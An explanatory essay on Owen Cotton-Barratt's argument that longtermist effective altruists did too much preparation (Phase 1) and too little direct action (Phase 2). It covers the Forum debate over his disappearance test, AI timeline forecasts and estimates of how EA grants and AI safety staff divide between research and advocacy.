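# "Phase 2 work": Owen Cotton-Barratt's case for longtermists to act as well as prepare

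## What are Phase 1, Phase 1.5 and Phase 2 work?

"Phase 2 work" is a term from the effective altruism movement for actions that would do good even if the community behind them disappeared. Phase 1 work is preparation: gathering money, people and influence, and working out what to do with them. Owen Cotton-Barratt drew the distinction in *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 April 2022. He used it to argue that the movement's longtermists were preparing too much and acting too little.

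Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. According to its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement includes tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, with projects that range from malaria nets to research on the future of AI. Longtermists in the movement hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. "Longtermist EA" means the people, funders and organisations in EA who choose their work mainly for its effects on the far future. Much of that work concerns existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A large share of it is AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

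Cotton-Barratt wrote as an insider. The profile *Owen Cotton-Barratt* on the movement's website lists a doctorate in pure mathematics, a post as Director of Research at the Centre for Effective Altruism and a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the institute he ran a two-year programme for junior researchers. Training researchers is Phase 1 work by his own definition, so he had helped to create the balance he was criticising. In *AMA*, Cotton-Barratt (2020) told Forum readers that he had been thinking about EA and longtermist strategy for most of a decade. He is now a research consultant, and Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page lists nine articles, mostly on uses of AI, that he co-wrote between March 2025 and April 2026.

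### The disappearance test

The post starts from a two-step strategy for doing good. In Phase 1 a community acquires resources and works out what to do, and in Phase 2 it spends the resources on doing things. Phase 1 is necessary, but Cotton-Barratt stressed that it has no impact on its own.

Phase 1 includes action as well as research, so the two phases do not correspond to research and action. Cotton-Barratt included in Phase 1 both global priorities research, the academic study of which problems matter most, and public-facing work such as running a campus stall for new students or writing a popular book about longtermism. All of these prepare the community for work it has yet to do.

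Cotton-Barratt proposed telling the phases apart by asking, "if the entire community disappeared, would the effects still be good for the world?" He tried this test on several activities.

| Activity | Would the good survive? | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money, recruiting people, gaining influence | No. The resources were for the community to use later. | 1 |
| Research that informs later longtermist work or wins the community influence | No. The people who were going to use it have gone. | 1 |
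| Writing an AI alignment textbook | Yes. Other people could still learn from it. | 2 |
| Spreading scope sensitivity, or concern about existential risk, through society | Unclear | Grey area |

Scope sensitivity means caring more about a problem the bigger it is. Cotton-Barratt did not say why spreading it falls in a grey area, but one plausible reason is that it has two kinds of benefit. If the public worries about existential risk, the longtermist community will gain recruits and donors, which is a Phase 1 benefit. Voters and officials might also act on that worry without any help from longtermists, and that benefit would outlast the community.

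Research can fall into either category. A textbook and an internal strategy memo are both intellectual work, but they differ in who has to use them before they do any good.

### Phase 1.5: plans for Phase 2

Cotton-Barratt used "Phase 1.5" for developing concrete plans for Phase 2 work and debating their merits. Under the disappearance test this is still preparation, since a plan has no effect once its intended users are gone. He found such work rare. He saw a great deal of foundational research, and constant discussion of which job a person should take or which project an organisation should start, but few discussions that directly compared kinds of Phase 2 work. The exceptions he welcomed included a post on concrete biosecurity projects and a list of project ideas from the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker.

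Cotton-Barratt (2022) illustrated what he had in mind in a companion post, *What do we want the world to look like in 10 years?*, published minutes before the main one. It describes a group exercise in which participants list ways the world might differ in a decade and ask which of those differences matter most for a good future. He had first run it in workshops with Becca Kagan and Damon Binder, and groups with enough time came up with hundreds of ideas. The post lists eight, including low tensions between great powers and the ability to monitor and respond to new pathogens so well that a civilisation-ending pandemic is almost impossible. Another is the alignment textbook, which should set out the problem in unambiguous technical terms and give strong technical researchers an easy way in.

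None of the eight describes a larger or richer EA movement. This is relevant to Phase 1.5 because Cotton-Barratt noted in the main post that the exercise prompts this kind of thinking especially when people leave out the movement's future success.

He chose ten years because he thought longtermists had analysed very distant goals ("ensure AI is aligned") and immediate plans, but had said little about the period between, through which any immediate plan must achieve its long-term effects. The exercise differs from cause prioritisation, the EA practice of ranking problem areas, which in his view nudges people towards naming a single best cause and stopping there. People have different strengths and unusual opportunities come up, so it helps to have views on a range of goals. Ideally, each goal would be precise enough that someone waking up in ten years could tell at once whether the world had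 reached it, though he accepted vaguer versions as a start.

Commenting on that post, Stefan Schubert suggested that the medium term gets less attention because it may be harder to predict than the near or the very far future. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will certainly have arrived after five. Schubert still agreed that longtermists should study the medium term more.

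Mauricio, a commenter on the main post, asked whether the "concrete plans" of Phase 1.5 meant identifying intermediate goals, such as more high-skill immigration to the United States, or choosing tactics, such as lobbying senators to expand a work programme for foreign students. The wording suggested tactics, but Mauricio thought that the community did not yet know its intermediate goals on AI and so needed earlier-phase work before it could choose tactics. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant both. He agreed that goals were the bottleneck, but added that choosing them well might take a fair amount of tactical thinking. This is sensible, since it is hard to judge a goal without some idea of how to reach it. It also makes Phase 1.5 a broad category, covering everything from grand strategy to lobbying plans.

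### Who disappears, and when?

Aaron Scher, who organised an EA group at a liberal arts college, agreed in a comment on the post that the community needed more implementation. But he could not get clear answers from the test. He asked whether he should imagine all the members vanishing, or only the community dissolving while its former members carry on.

His example was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an alignment research group in Berkeley, ran with Lightcone Infrastructure in January 2022. If the participants vanished along with the community, everything they learned would be lost, but if they remained, they would probably go on to do useful work. Scher said he would keep working on alignment if the EA community disappeared and he did not.

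The facts about the course mostly favour calling it Phase 1 work, because it recruited and trained people for the community's own projects. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck Shlegeris (2021) planned to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists". *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, by Shlegeris and Max Nadeau (2022), reports that 28 people took part and that Redwood hired three of them, as well as three teaching assistants.

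But MLAB taught general skills. Participants built well-known image and language models from scratch, and Shlegeris thought the best curriculum for machine-learning jobs elsewhere would not be very different. These skills would certainly outlast the community, but they might not do any good, because an engineer with no interest in alignment could use them to make AI systems more powerful. The teaching material has also spread. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertises a British course that builds on MLAB's curriculum, but its organiser, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, has much the same aims as the people in Berkeley.

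Scher's next case was the board of OpenAI. He valued outreach to its voting members because he would have called it "a huge win" if they all belonged to the EA community or shared its beliefs. Such outreach looks like Phase 1 because it builds the influence of EA ideas. But a director might come to share the concern about AI without taking part in the community. If belonging to the community means taking part in it, this director would remain after the disappearance and keep making careful decisions, which would make the outreach Phase 2. If belonging means agreeing with the ideas, the director would disappear with everyone else.

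Cotton-Barratt came closest to settling this when another commenter asked who "we" were and offered the payments company Wave as a possible counterexample. He answered that by longtermist EA he meant work that people had come to see as a high priority after thinking hard about how much of their impact lies in the far future. This defines the community's work by the reasoning behind it rather than by membership, but leaves unclear how to classify someone who has been persuaded of one conclusion and ignores the rest.

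Events at OpenAI later gave some support to classifying board seats as Phase 1. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the EA movement. The Forum post *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO "in principle"* (2023) noted that both were set to leave the board. Influence of this kind is a resource whose value depends on what its holders manage to do with it while they have it.

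Scher also asked when an effect has to occur to count. A university degree helps nobody on graduation day, and he thought the same was true of the first half of many careers, when people are mostly building skills. All of this training fails the test if only effects at the instant the community vanishes count, but much of it passes if later effects count and the people survive.

Scher did not accept even the textbook, the post's clearest example, as Phase 2 work. He roughly estimated that a textbook is some 50 steps away from a world that AI has not destroyed, or ten if the book happens to contain a solution. Someone reads it, gets a job at an AI lab, becomes influential, makes one model slightly better aligned and publishes the method. Thirty others do something similar, and eventually somebody combines their work. Scher believed that almost nobody outside the alignment community was working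 on the problem, and that losing the community would cut humanity's chances of survival by at least half. He thought a textbook left behind in such a world would be better than no textbook, "but not by much".

Taken literally, Scher's objection does not overturn Cotton-Barratt's verdict, because the test is whether the effects would be good, and Scher granted that they would be, slightly. But his objection does show that passing the test is a poor guide to how much good an activity does. A minor Phase 2 project could easily be worth less than an excellent piece of recruiting.

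Scher's policy example is harder to answer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, might write an excellent plan for governing advanced AI. Scher reasoned that if policymakers would not read the plan once the people who wrote it had disappeared, it is Phase 1 work, and that policy work stays in Phase 1 until a measure has enough momentum to pass without the community. A project can therefore change phase while it is under way.

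Needing further steps cannot be enough to put an activity in Phase 1, because then hardly anything would be left in Phase 2. Cotton-Barratt himself remarked in 2020 that most of what people do has its value "filtered through what future people do", and that this would hold even for someone who could set policies directly. The more workable reading is that an activity counts as Phase 2 when people outside the community could take the remaining steps and plausibly would. On that reading, he and Scher had a factual disagreement about how many capable outsiders were ready to use an alignment textbook in 2022.

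Cotton-Barratt did not offer this repair. He conceded to Scher that he had not defined the concepts perfectly, and said that any repair would probably leave other flaws. He said his aim was to keep EA honest about whether its resources ever do any good.

### The case of technical safety research

The trouble over outsiders was worst for technical work on AI. Cotton-Barratt puts almost all alignment research in Phase 1, arguing that it mostly guides what future alignment researchers investigate or gains influence for its authors. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied that most of his work seemed to be Phase 2 by the post's definition, but he doubted this because the post claimed that so little Phase 2 work existed. He was also unsure how to classify the work of Redwood Research, Rohin Shah at DeepMind and Chris Olah at Anthropic.

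Cotton-Barratt traced the uncertainty to the question of how far the future alignment research community counts as part of longtermist EA. His impression was that Redwood's work was Phase 1, though it might later produce research that qualified as Phase 2. Olah's earlier work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, felt like Phase 2. He thought Olah's newer work was Phase 1 if the insights mostly stayed inside Anthropic, and closer to Phase 2 if they improved general understanding. Steinhardt's research on robustness and the science of machine learning looked like Phase 2 to him. He did not classify Shah's work.

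Shlegeris, who worked at Redwood, disagreed. He thought Redwood's adversarial training, which prepares a model by confronting it with inputs designed to make it fail, felt more like Phase 2 than Olah's old interpretability work did. He considered Redwood's own interpretability research similarly Phase 2. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had perhaps been viewing Olah's work from a distance and Redwood's close up, and that Shlegeris might be right. He asked whether Shlegeris had a direct application in mind or just meant that the work was fewer steps from being applied.

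That follow-up question shows that there are two different tests here, one of how close a technique is to use in a real product and the other, Cotton-Barratt's, of whether outsiders would benefit. Adversarial training may well be nearer to use than interpretability is, but a technique one step from use can still depend entirely on a longtermist lab to take that step. The definition is also loose enough to leave plenty of room for people to classify their own work as Phase 2. Shlegeris was judging his own organisation, and commenters on behalf of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site, and Elicit, an AI research tool, likewise claimed Phase 2 for their products.

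Cotton-Barratt was firmer about recruitment. One commenter proposed that the best Phase 2 work was to draw researchers away from AI capabilities, the effort to make systems more powerful, and into safety. The commenter understood Phase 1 as whatever reduces uncertainty about what to do, and Phase 2 as whatever is valuable for its impact. Cotton-Barratt called the proposal "archetypically Phase 1" because recruiting builds up resources, though he noted a slight complication, that the safety field is not quite the same as EA. He did not mention that a researcher who moves to safety also stops doing capabilities work, and if that slows dangerous development, the benefit does not depend on the community.

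The test works well when it is obvious who benefits. A system that catches new pathogens early protects people who have never heard of longtermism, while money in a longtermist fund protects nobody until someone spends it. For safety research, the answer depends on who uses it, which can change. An interpretability paper might be Phase 1 while only labs close to EA use it, and Phase 2 once engineers elsewhere do. *Effective altruism in depth* now puts the number of alignment researchers at a few thousand and credits people in the movement with helping to create the field, but it does not say how many of those researchers belong to the movement. Two people could agree on every fact about a lab's research and still put it in different phases because they disagree about who counts as part of the community.

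## Why act before the preparation is finished?

In 2015, seven years before Cotton-Barratt's post, Peter Hurford warned effective altruists about what he called the "meta trap". Meta work supports a cause indirectly, for example by persuading other people to donate to malaria charities instead of donating yourself. It is attractive because anyone who gets two people to donate in their place has doubled their impact, but Hurford worried about what would happen if most of the movement reasoned this way. On his grumpier days, he feared that EA might become like the "Club Club" he had joked about as a student, which existed only to advertise itself and recruit members.

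Hurford described a plan, a version of which he had funded, in which a donor pays someone to find mentors, the mentors advise new student groups, the groups recruit students, and the students go on to donate to effective charities. The plan can fail at any step. If a chain has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time (numbers chosen only for illustration), the whole chain succeeds about a third of the time. He also used the saying, usually credited to Abraham Lincoln, about having six hours to chop down a tree and spending the first four sharpening the axe. Unlike the woodcutter, a movement doesn't know how much time it has, so it may run out of time while still preparing.

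In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Shah (2016) considered a real Club Club unlikely, because the direct work would vanish only if some organisation in the chain drastically changed direction. He worried more that long chains magnify errors, because if every organisation slightly overestimates its impact, the one at the top will greatly overestimate its own.

Many readers took Hurford to have shown that EA was doing too much meta work. Todd (2015), of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied in *Why we need more meta* that Hurford had not shown this, because he had not said where the balance lay and why it was wrong. Todd guessed that meta work took less than 5% of EA's resources and that the best share was 10–20%. In 2014 donors had given about $40 million on the recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, while meta organisations had spent only a couple of million. A commenter who checked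 the budgets found $3.2 million for meta work against $62 million, or about 5%. Todd thought people had the opposite impression because the effective altruists they met at events and on the Forum were the ones keenest on meta work.

This is a good answer for EA as a whole, but it depends on GiveWell's donors, whose money mostly paid for global health programmes. Longtermists do not count those programmes as part of their own effort, and the result could be very different if the calculation left them out.

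Cotton-Barratt called the longtermists' problem an "inaction trap". He said it was related to the meta trap, except that longtermists did a great deal of object-level work, meaning work on the problems themselves, especially AI. But object-level work can still be only preparation. For example, a group can study pandemics for ten years without anyone outside it using the results.

### The case for preparing first

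The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave longtermists a serious argument for putting preparation first in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an article for the Global Priorities Project. He observed that people are nearsighted about distant threats. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Money, influence and recruits are safer investments because longtermists can direct them at whatever turns out to be important. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on choosing a direction was worth ten times as much.

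He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or that won academic respect for the field. He also noted that a movement would be hard to sustain if its work stayed abstract for too long. But in each case, the early work was valuable for what it added to later efforts. His argument assumed plenty of time. In the surveys he relied on, the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left about 25 to 35 years before most of the risk.

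### Reasons to do both at once

Cotton-Barratt agreed that Phase 1 work should come mostly at the start. He gave five reasons for doing some Phase 2 work alongside it, and they are not equally strong.

One reason to act early is that people who do some of the work learn what the preparation needs to achieve. Evan Price, a commenter on the post, suggested that alignment researchers might assume every AI developer will adopt a solution once it exists, then find out from attempts to influence foreign governments that some will not. The aim would then have to change, perhaps to solving alignment and also being first to build advanced AI. This is a strong reason because one such discovery can redirect years of research, but only if the people acting and the people planning talk to each other.

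He also expected Phase 2 work to have better feedback loops. A commenter on Shah's essay had made a similar point in 2016, asking whether in ten years the EA community would rather consist of people with a decade's experience of meta causes or include a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Longtermists, however, get only partial feedback. The operators of a system for detecting new pathogens can learn from whether it detects outbreaks, but they won't find out whether it has made humanity more likely to survive the century. In a reply to another commenter, John Halstead, Cotton-Barratt conceded that longtermist projects lacked feedback on long-term outcomes and said they would often need excellent analysts working inside them.

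Organisations and careers also change direction slowly. A community that has spent years learning to recruit students cannot start running vaccine trials the moment it decides to. How much early action this justifies depends on how long retraining takes and how far away the crucial moment is. If retraining takes three years and the crucial moment is twenty years away, it justifies only a small early start.

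Demonstrated successes also attract people. Shah, summarising Hurford, gave the example of GiveWell, which helped the movement grow by doing excellent research without concentrating on outreach. This may be the least important of the five reasons, because recruitment is a Phase 1 benefit and a few successes might be enough to provide it. The projects that most impress newcomers may also do little for the far future.

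Cotton-Barratt took this argument further in the comments. He could imagine a corrupted EA that kept gathering resources and never used them well. It could describe its own importance as convincingly as an honest movement could, but it could not point to achievements. His slogan for this was "Phase 2 work guarantees EA isn't a Ponzi scheme". "Guarantees" is too strong, since a corrupt movement could pay for a few showpiece projects, and people can't see a reduction in existential risk the way they can see a bed net. Still, a community that regularly has to produce something outsiders can use will find it harder to fool itself.

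### How much time is left?

The remaining reason is that nobody knows the deadline for the crucial work, and some of the best opportunities may exist only early on. Cotton-Barratt had worked on this question before. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared extra work on AI safety for a world where human-level AI comes "soon", within 20 years, with extra work for a world where it comes 20 to 70 years out. In his simpler model, the value of the soon work relative to the later work is the product of three ratios:

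- how likely the soon scenario is, compared with the later one
- how relevant today's work would be to the soon scenario, compared with the later one
- how much work the later problem will receive in total, compared with the soon one.

The last ratio matters because work has diminishing returns, so an extra year adds less to a problem that thousands of people will eventually study. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was much less likely. A second model counted only the future work that today's work would lead to. It multiplied 0.22 by 3, the ratio of past work on the two problems, and got 0.66, which favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results.

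Forecasts have since moved a long way towards "soon". If the two scenarios were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, the models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour the soon scenario. The other ratios will have changed too, so these figures show only the direction of the change. The models support object-level work, which is not necessarily Phase 2 work. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 example was research on how to give an AI system the right values, which he would probably have placed in Phase 1 by 2022.

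Some current forecasts leave very little time to prepare. In the AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

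Ord expects a longer wait. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In July he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin 2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, could easily be more than a decade away. Both statements came before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

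The value of preparation depends heavily on which forecast is right. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) estimated that the typical member of a university EA group is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, which means 2028 at the earliest. If Lifland and colleagues are right, these recruits will arrive after AI has overtaken the researchers they hoped to join. Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book kept 80% of its expected value. He concluded that people worried about AI were probably underrating slow projects such as founding a field, building a movement or training students. Most of these are Phase 1 work, and anyone who accepts the November forecast should discount them much more heavily.

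But a short deadline favours action only if somebody knows of a useful action. It makes slow preparation less valuable without making a bad policy any better. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a given timeline is from how much good people could do if it came true. Lifland and colleagues do have an action in mind, an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development followed by an international agreement. The deadline is a strong argument for Phase 2 work now if one agrees with them, and an argument for working out a plan quickly if one sees no action that would help.

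### Plans and execution

Cotton-Barratt also tried to explain how a community of careful people could get stuck. Planning (Phase 1.5) and execution (Phase 2) are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. When both are scarce, neither looks worthwhile, because there is no point in carrying out poor plans or improving plans that nobody will carry out.

A toy model, not Cotton-Barratt's own, shows how this can happen. In the model, value equals the quality of plans multiplied by the amount of execution, and each extra unit of either takes 2 units of resources. The community starts with one unit of each, so the initial value is 1.

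| Move from (1, 1) to | Gain in value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1): slightly better plans | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (5, 1): much better plans, no more execution | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| (3, 3): moderately more of both | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (5, 5): much more of both | 24 | 16 | +8 |

Someone who considers one small step at a time will always decide to stay where they are, and so will someone who improves only the plans, no matter how much. The community gains only if it increases planning and action together, to a point beyond (3, 3). Cotton-Barratt hoped for a virtuous cycle in which people are more willing to try better plans, and trying them makes people think harder about which plans are good.

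The result depends on the assumption that doubling both inputs quadruples the value. If value were instead the square root of the product, moving to (5, 5) would gain only 4 for the same cost of 16, so staying put would be correct. The model therefore shows only that such a trap is possible. Longtermists might have been doing little Phase 2 work because little of it was worth doing at the time.

### What if the crucial work is alignment?

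If AI alignment is the most important problem, and almost all research on it is Phase 1, as Cotton-Barratt thought, then a community that does almost entirely Phase 1 work might have its priorities right.

Cotton-Barratt gave two reasons why his call to act still stood. First, many people are not suited to alignment research, and they could do other useful work even if AI determines how the future goes. Second, alignment researchers who ask "how does this end up helping?" are less likely to produce useless research. The first reason is convincing about how people should spend their time but weaker about funding, since a funder who thinks alignment matters most can always offer more money to people who are suited to it. The second is good advice, but anyone can follow it without leaving Phase 1.

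Aaron Scher, who had questioned the definition, also challenged the call to act. He cared about impact, not implementation. He thought the community should wait if waiting would do the most good, and that a post praising action made this easy to forget. He warned of groups that turn to logistics to avoid a harder and more distressing problem.

He could not think of a promising Phase 2 project in alignment either. He thought a United Nations division to monitor computing power would be very intractable. Prizes for alignment research might count as Phase 2, but the winning work would probably end up as a forum post that only the community read. Increasing the number and skill of people working on the problem, by contrast, looked "robustly good" to him. He also feared accidental harm from acting soon, when "we have no idea what we're doing". He would have changed his mind if shown a specific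 plan in which more Phase 2 activity raised the expected value of the future.

In reply, Cotton-Barratt conceded that AI was extremely important and that the field was mostly not ready for Phase 2. He worried that much of the work on AI missed what would end up mattering, and he thought more Phase 1.5 work would help. He still wanted some Phase 2 work on things that affect how well AI goes but aren't directly about alignment. Real projects there would push people to plan seriously, and the habit might spread to questions such as how to handle the deployment of advanced AI.

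This is a reasonable answer to the lack of ideas, because Scher was asking for a specific plan and Phase 1.5 is the work of producing one. It is a weaker answer to the fear of harm, because planning can reveal some dangerous projects in advance, but Cotton-Barratt did not say how anyone would recognise the rest. After this exchange, his case for more Phase 2 work is strongest outside alignment, in areas such as biosecurity where people could already name projects.

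Cotton-Barratt was arguing for a shift at the margin. He wrote that Phase 1 activity was "great", and that longtermists were right to give it far more attention than it would deserve in most fields. He thought only that they were "noticeably above the optimum". His five reasons show that the best amount of Phase 2 work is more than none, but not how much more. He therefore also needs what Todd demanded of Hurford, an estimate of how longtermists' work was actually divided between the two phases.

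### The question in 2025

MacAskill, a philosopher who founded the donation-pledge organisation Giving What We Can with Ord, reopened the issue in October 2025. He wanted EA to take on making the transition to a world with AGI go well, which meant adding neglected problems such as AI-enabled coups and the welfare of AI systems to its work. He found the movement "intellectually adrift". He thought growth was valuable, but that it was more urgent to improve what EA did with its money and people, partly because fundraising and recruitment usually take years to produce results.

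Much of what MacAskill proposed was preparation, although his argument sounds like a case for Phase 2. He expected a period in which many people would discuss the new problems, some would build organisations or look for viable approaches, and most would pursue other careers until the area was ready for them. He compared this to the state of work on AI takeover and biological risks around 2014. In a comment in April 2026, Michael Dickens asked for something more definite. He wrote that if MacAskill favoured a pause once AI reached human level, then preparing for one, through an international agreement, red lines and tracking AI chips, should be at least as high a priority as the new causes.

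MacAskill had foreseen the complaint that he was turning EA into an intellectual club, and replied, "Definitely not - let's build, too!" Nick Laing, a commenter, thought building deserved more attention than that. Laing argued that EA's success did not depend on a continuous supply of new ideas, and that anyone judging the movement should consider how its "doers" were doing. His evidence included progress against factory farming and the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year, not counting money from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked funder. These are real achievements, but few of the items on Laing's list were longtermist, and several were publicity, such as an 80,000 Hours video with 7 million views. The list is therefore little help in judging whether longtermists had begun to act.

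MacAskill replied that EA could stop looking for new ideas if it had already found the best problems and divided its effort correctly among them. He did not believe it had, and he expected more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries. He feared that EA would become unable to change its priorities, like environmentalists who kept opposing nuclear power. Laing worried more that people would spend years becoming useful in one field and then leave it too soon for the next idea.

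## How much Phase 2 work was being done, and how much is done now?

Cotton-Barratt put his estimate in a footnote. When he drafted the post, about six months before publishing it, he guessed that Phase 2 work made up less than 5% of longtermist effort. By April 2022 he thought the share had grown. He wrote that it might still be below 5%, but he would "feel safer" saying below 10%. He still considered the share too low.

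Cotton-Barratt gave no calculation for either number. In the comments, he acknowledged to Jacob Steinhardt that he might be "just empirically wrong about these percentages of effort". He said that the AI work was ambiguous and that different parts of the community might be doing different things without hearing about one another.

The classification of AI alignment research could easily change the answer. If alignment research took half of all longtermist effort, and only a fifth of it were Phase 2, that alone would bring Phase 2's share of longtermist effort to 10%. Cotton-Barratt's estimate therefore depends on his view that almost all alignment research was Phase 1, which some of the researchers disputed.

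### Sorting the grants

Nine days after the post appeared, Benjamin Todd asked for a list of recent Open Philanthropy grants sorted by phase. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then the largest funder of longtermist EA work. Cotton-Barratt posted a "quick and dirty" version within an hour and a half. He went through nine months of grants, picked out those that seemed to have been made for longtermist reasons, and assigned each to a phase.

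He found 24 clearly longtermist grants, of which one was clearly Phase 2. That is about 4%, close to his original guess. But he both made the guess and sorted the grants, so the agreement is weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on how doubtful cases are treated.

| Grants counted as Phase 2 | Share |
|---|---|
| The one clear case | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| Also the "couple more" that he thought might well qualify | 3 of 24 (13%) |
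| Also three clear Phase 2 grants that may not have had longtermist motives | 6 of 27 (22%) |

He doubted that another "handful" of grants were Phase 2 but did not rule them out. If a handful means five, counting them all as Phase 2 would give 11 of 27, or 41%. That is surely too generous, but it shows that one list of grants can support a wide range of estimates.

A count of grants also gives a small grant the same weight as a huge one. Todd looked at the two largest, both of which Cotton-Barratt had put in Phase 1. One went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Washington think tank that Aaron Scher had used as an example. Cotton-Barratt didn't spell out his reason, but it was probably that a think tank mainly builds expertise and influence for later use. The other grant paid for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on trends in AI and their effects.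 Cotton-Barratt knew only what was on the grant page, but he thought the research would be useful because it fed into future strategy by "our crowd". He did not expect it to leave the world generally better off.

The verdict on CSET is the more doubtful of the two because, as Scher's example showed, it depends on whether officials would act on CSET's analysis without the people who wrote it. If they would, counting dollars might give a very different result from counting grants. Neither method would include the work of people paid from other sources, such as safety researchers at AI companies.

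### Who counts as "we"?

Lincoln Quirk, who ran the payments company Wave, asked where Cotton-Barratt's estimate had come from. He suspected that it was based on the Forum and on organisations with an EA label, which he called "a biased sample of a fuzzily-defined thing". Such organisations naturally lean towards Phase 1. Quirk thought that people influenced by EA did far more work in total, that most of it was Phase 2, and that it rarely appeared on the Forum. Wave had more than 2,000 staff and was founded on EA principles, but he assumed that nobody was counting it.

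Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, pointed out that Cotton-Barratt was writing about longtermist EA, which would exclude both Wave and donations through GiveWell. Cotton-Barratt confirmed this. Quirk acknowledged that he had not been considering longtermism when Wave began, and said this weakened his objection, "but only somewhat".

Kaufman later added that Wave's age did not rule it out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is older than EA, but Kaufman would count Open Philanthropy's grants to it, because Open Philanthropy made them for longtermist reasons. Wave would count too if someone could argue that expanding it was among the best ways to improve the long-run future. Kaufman was glad Wave existed, but not for that reason.

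Kaufman classes work as longtermist by its motive, then uses the disappearance test to determine its phase. A dollar from Open Philanthropy to the Johns Hopkins centre therefore counts as longtermist, while a dollar from a government to the same centre does not, even if both pay for the same pandemic planning. This is a sensible way to measure how a community spends its resources, but a poor way to measure how much protection the world is getting.

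Cotton-Barratt divided his answer to Quirk into rough percentages. About half was Kaufman's point, and in about 20% he admitted that his sample was probably biased. The remaining 30% was that longtermists should not expect all Phase 2 work to happen inside organisations with an EA label, but that those organisations were doing too little of the planning that would connect them to Phase 2 work elsewhere. This last criticism is the part of his case that depends least on how much Phase 2 work was being done, because it could be true whether the share was 5% or 40%.

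### Researchers and advocates in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures cover only AI and are based on a different division of the work. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens reviewed AI safety projects and concluded that efforts to get governments and companies to adopt safety measures were neglected. The executive summary gives a "quick estimate" that implementation receives less than 10% as much funding as research, which would make it at most about 9% of the two combined.

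This is much weaker evidence for Cotton-Barratt's figure than it appears. Rethink Priorities wrote the summary, and in the main text Dickens said he had made no serious attempt to compare the volume of research with that of policy and advocacy. He had a "sense" that research received much more.

For policy work alone, Dickens relied on a count by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In 2025, Green-Lowe went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and classified people mainly by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Advocates were about 22% of the total. He left out technical alignment researchers, who would have made the advocates' share much smaller. He also left out the ten people at his own group, which was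 running out of money. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

This is the best count of its kind, but Green-Lowe was arguing for more advocacy and did not publish his list of names. Segerie (2026) cited a ratio of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Segerie, who runs a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, took the ratio from the 2025 count, so it does not show that the ratio had stayed the same for a year.

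McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that technical AI safety work grew from the equivalent of 300 full-time staff in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and non-technical work from 100 to about 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from a quarter to 45%. Segerie thought that only about a fifth of those 500 people were doing advocacy, which would be about 100 people, or 9% of the whole field.

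### Why advocacy is not the same as Phase 2

These ratios do not measure Phase 2 work, because the disappearance test does not divide people into researchers who prepare and advocates who act. An advocate who spends a year getting to know congressional staff has gained influence, which Cotton-Barratt put in Phase 1. The work counts as Phase 2 only if the staff would go on to do something useful without the advocate.

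Segerie's own evidence suggests that they often would not. He argued that policymakers need to hear about a risk repeatedly, from several independent people, before they make it a priority. He cited a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If officials are similar, a first meeting would lose most of its effect unless somebody remained to hold a second.

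Segerie also reported that about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Their concern might now outlast the people who first raised it. But Cotton-Barratt treated spreading such concern as a grey area.

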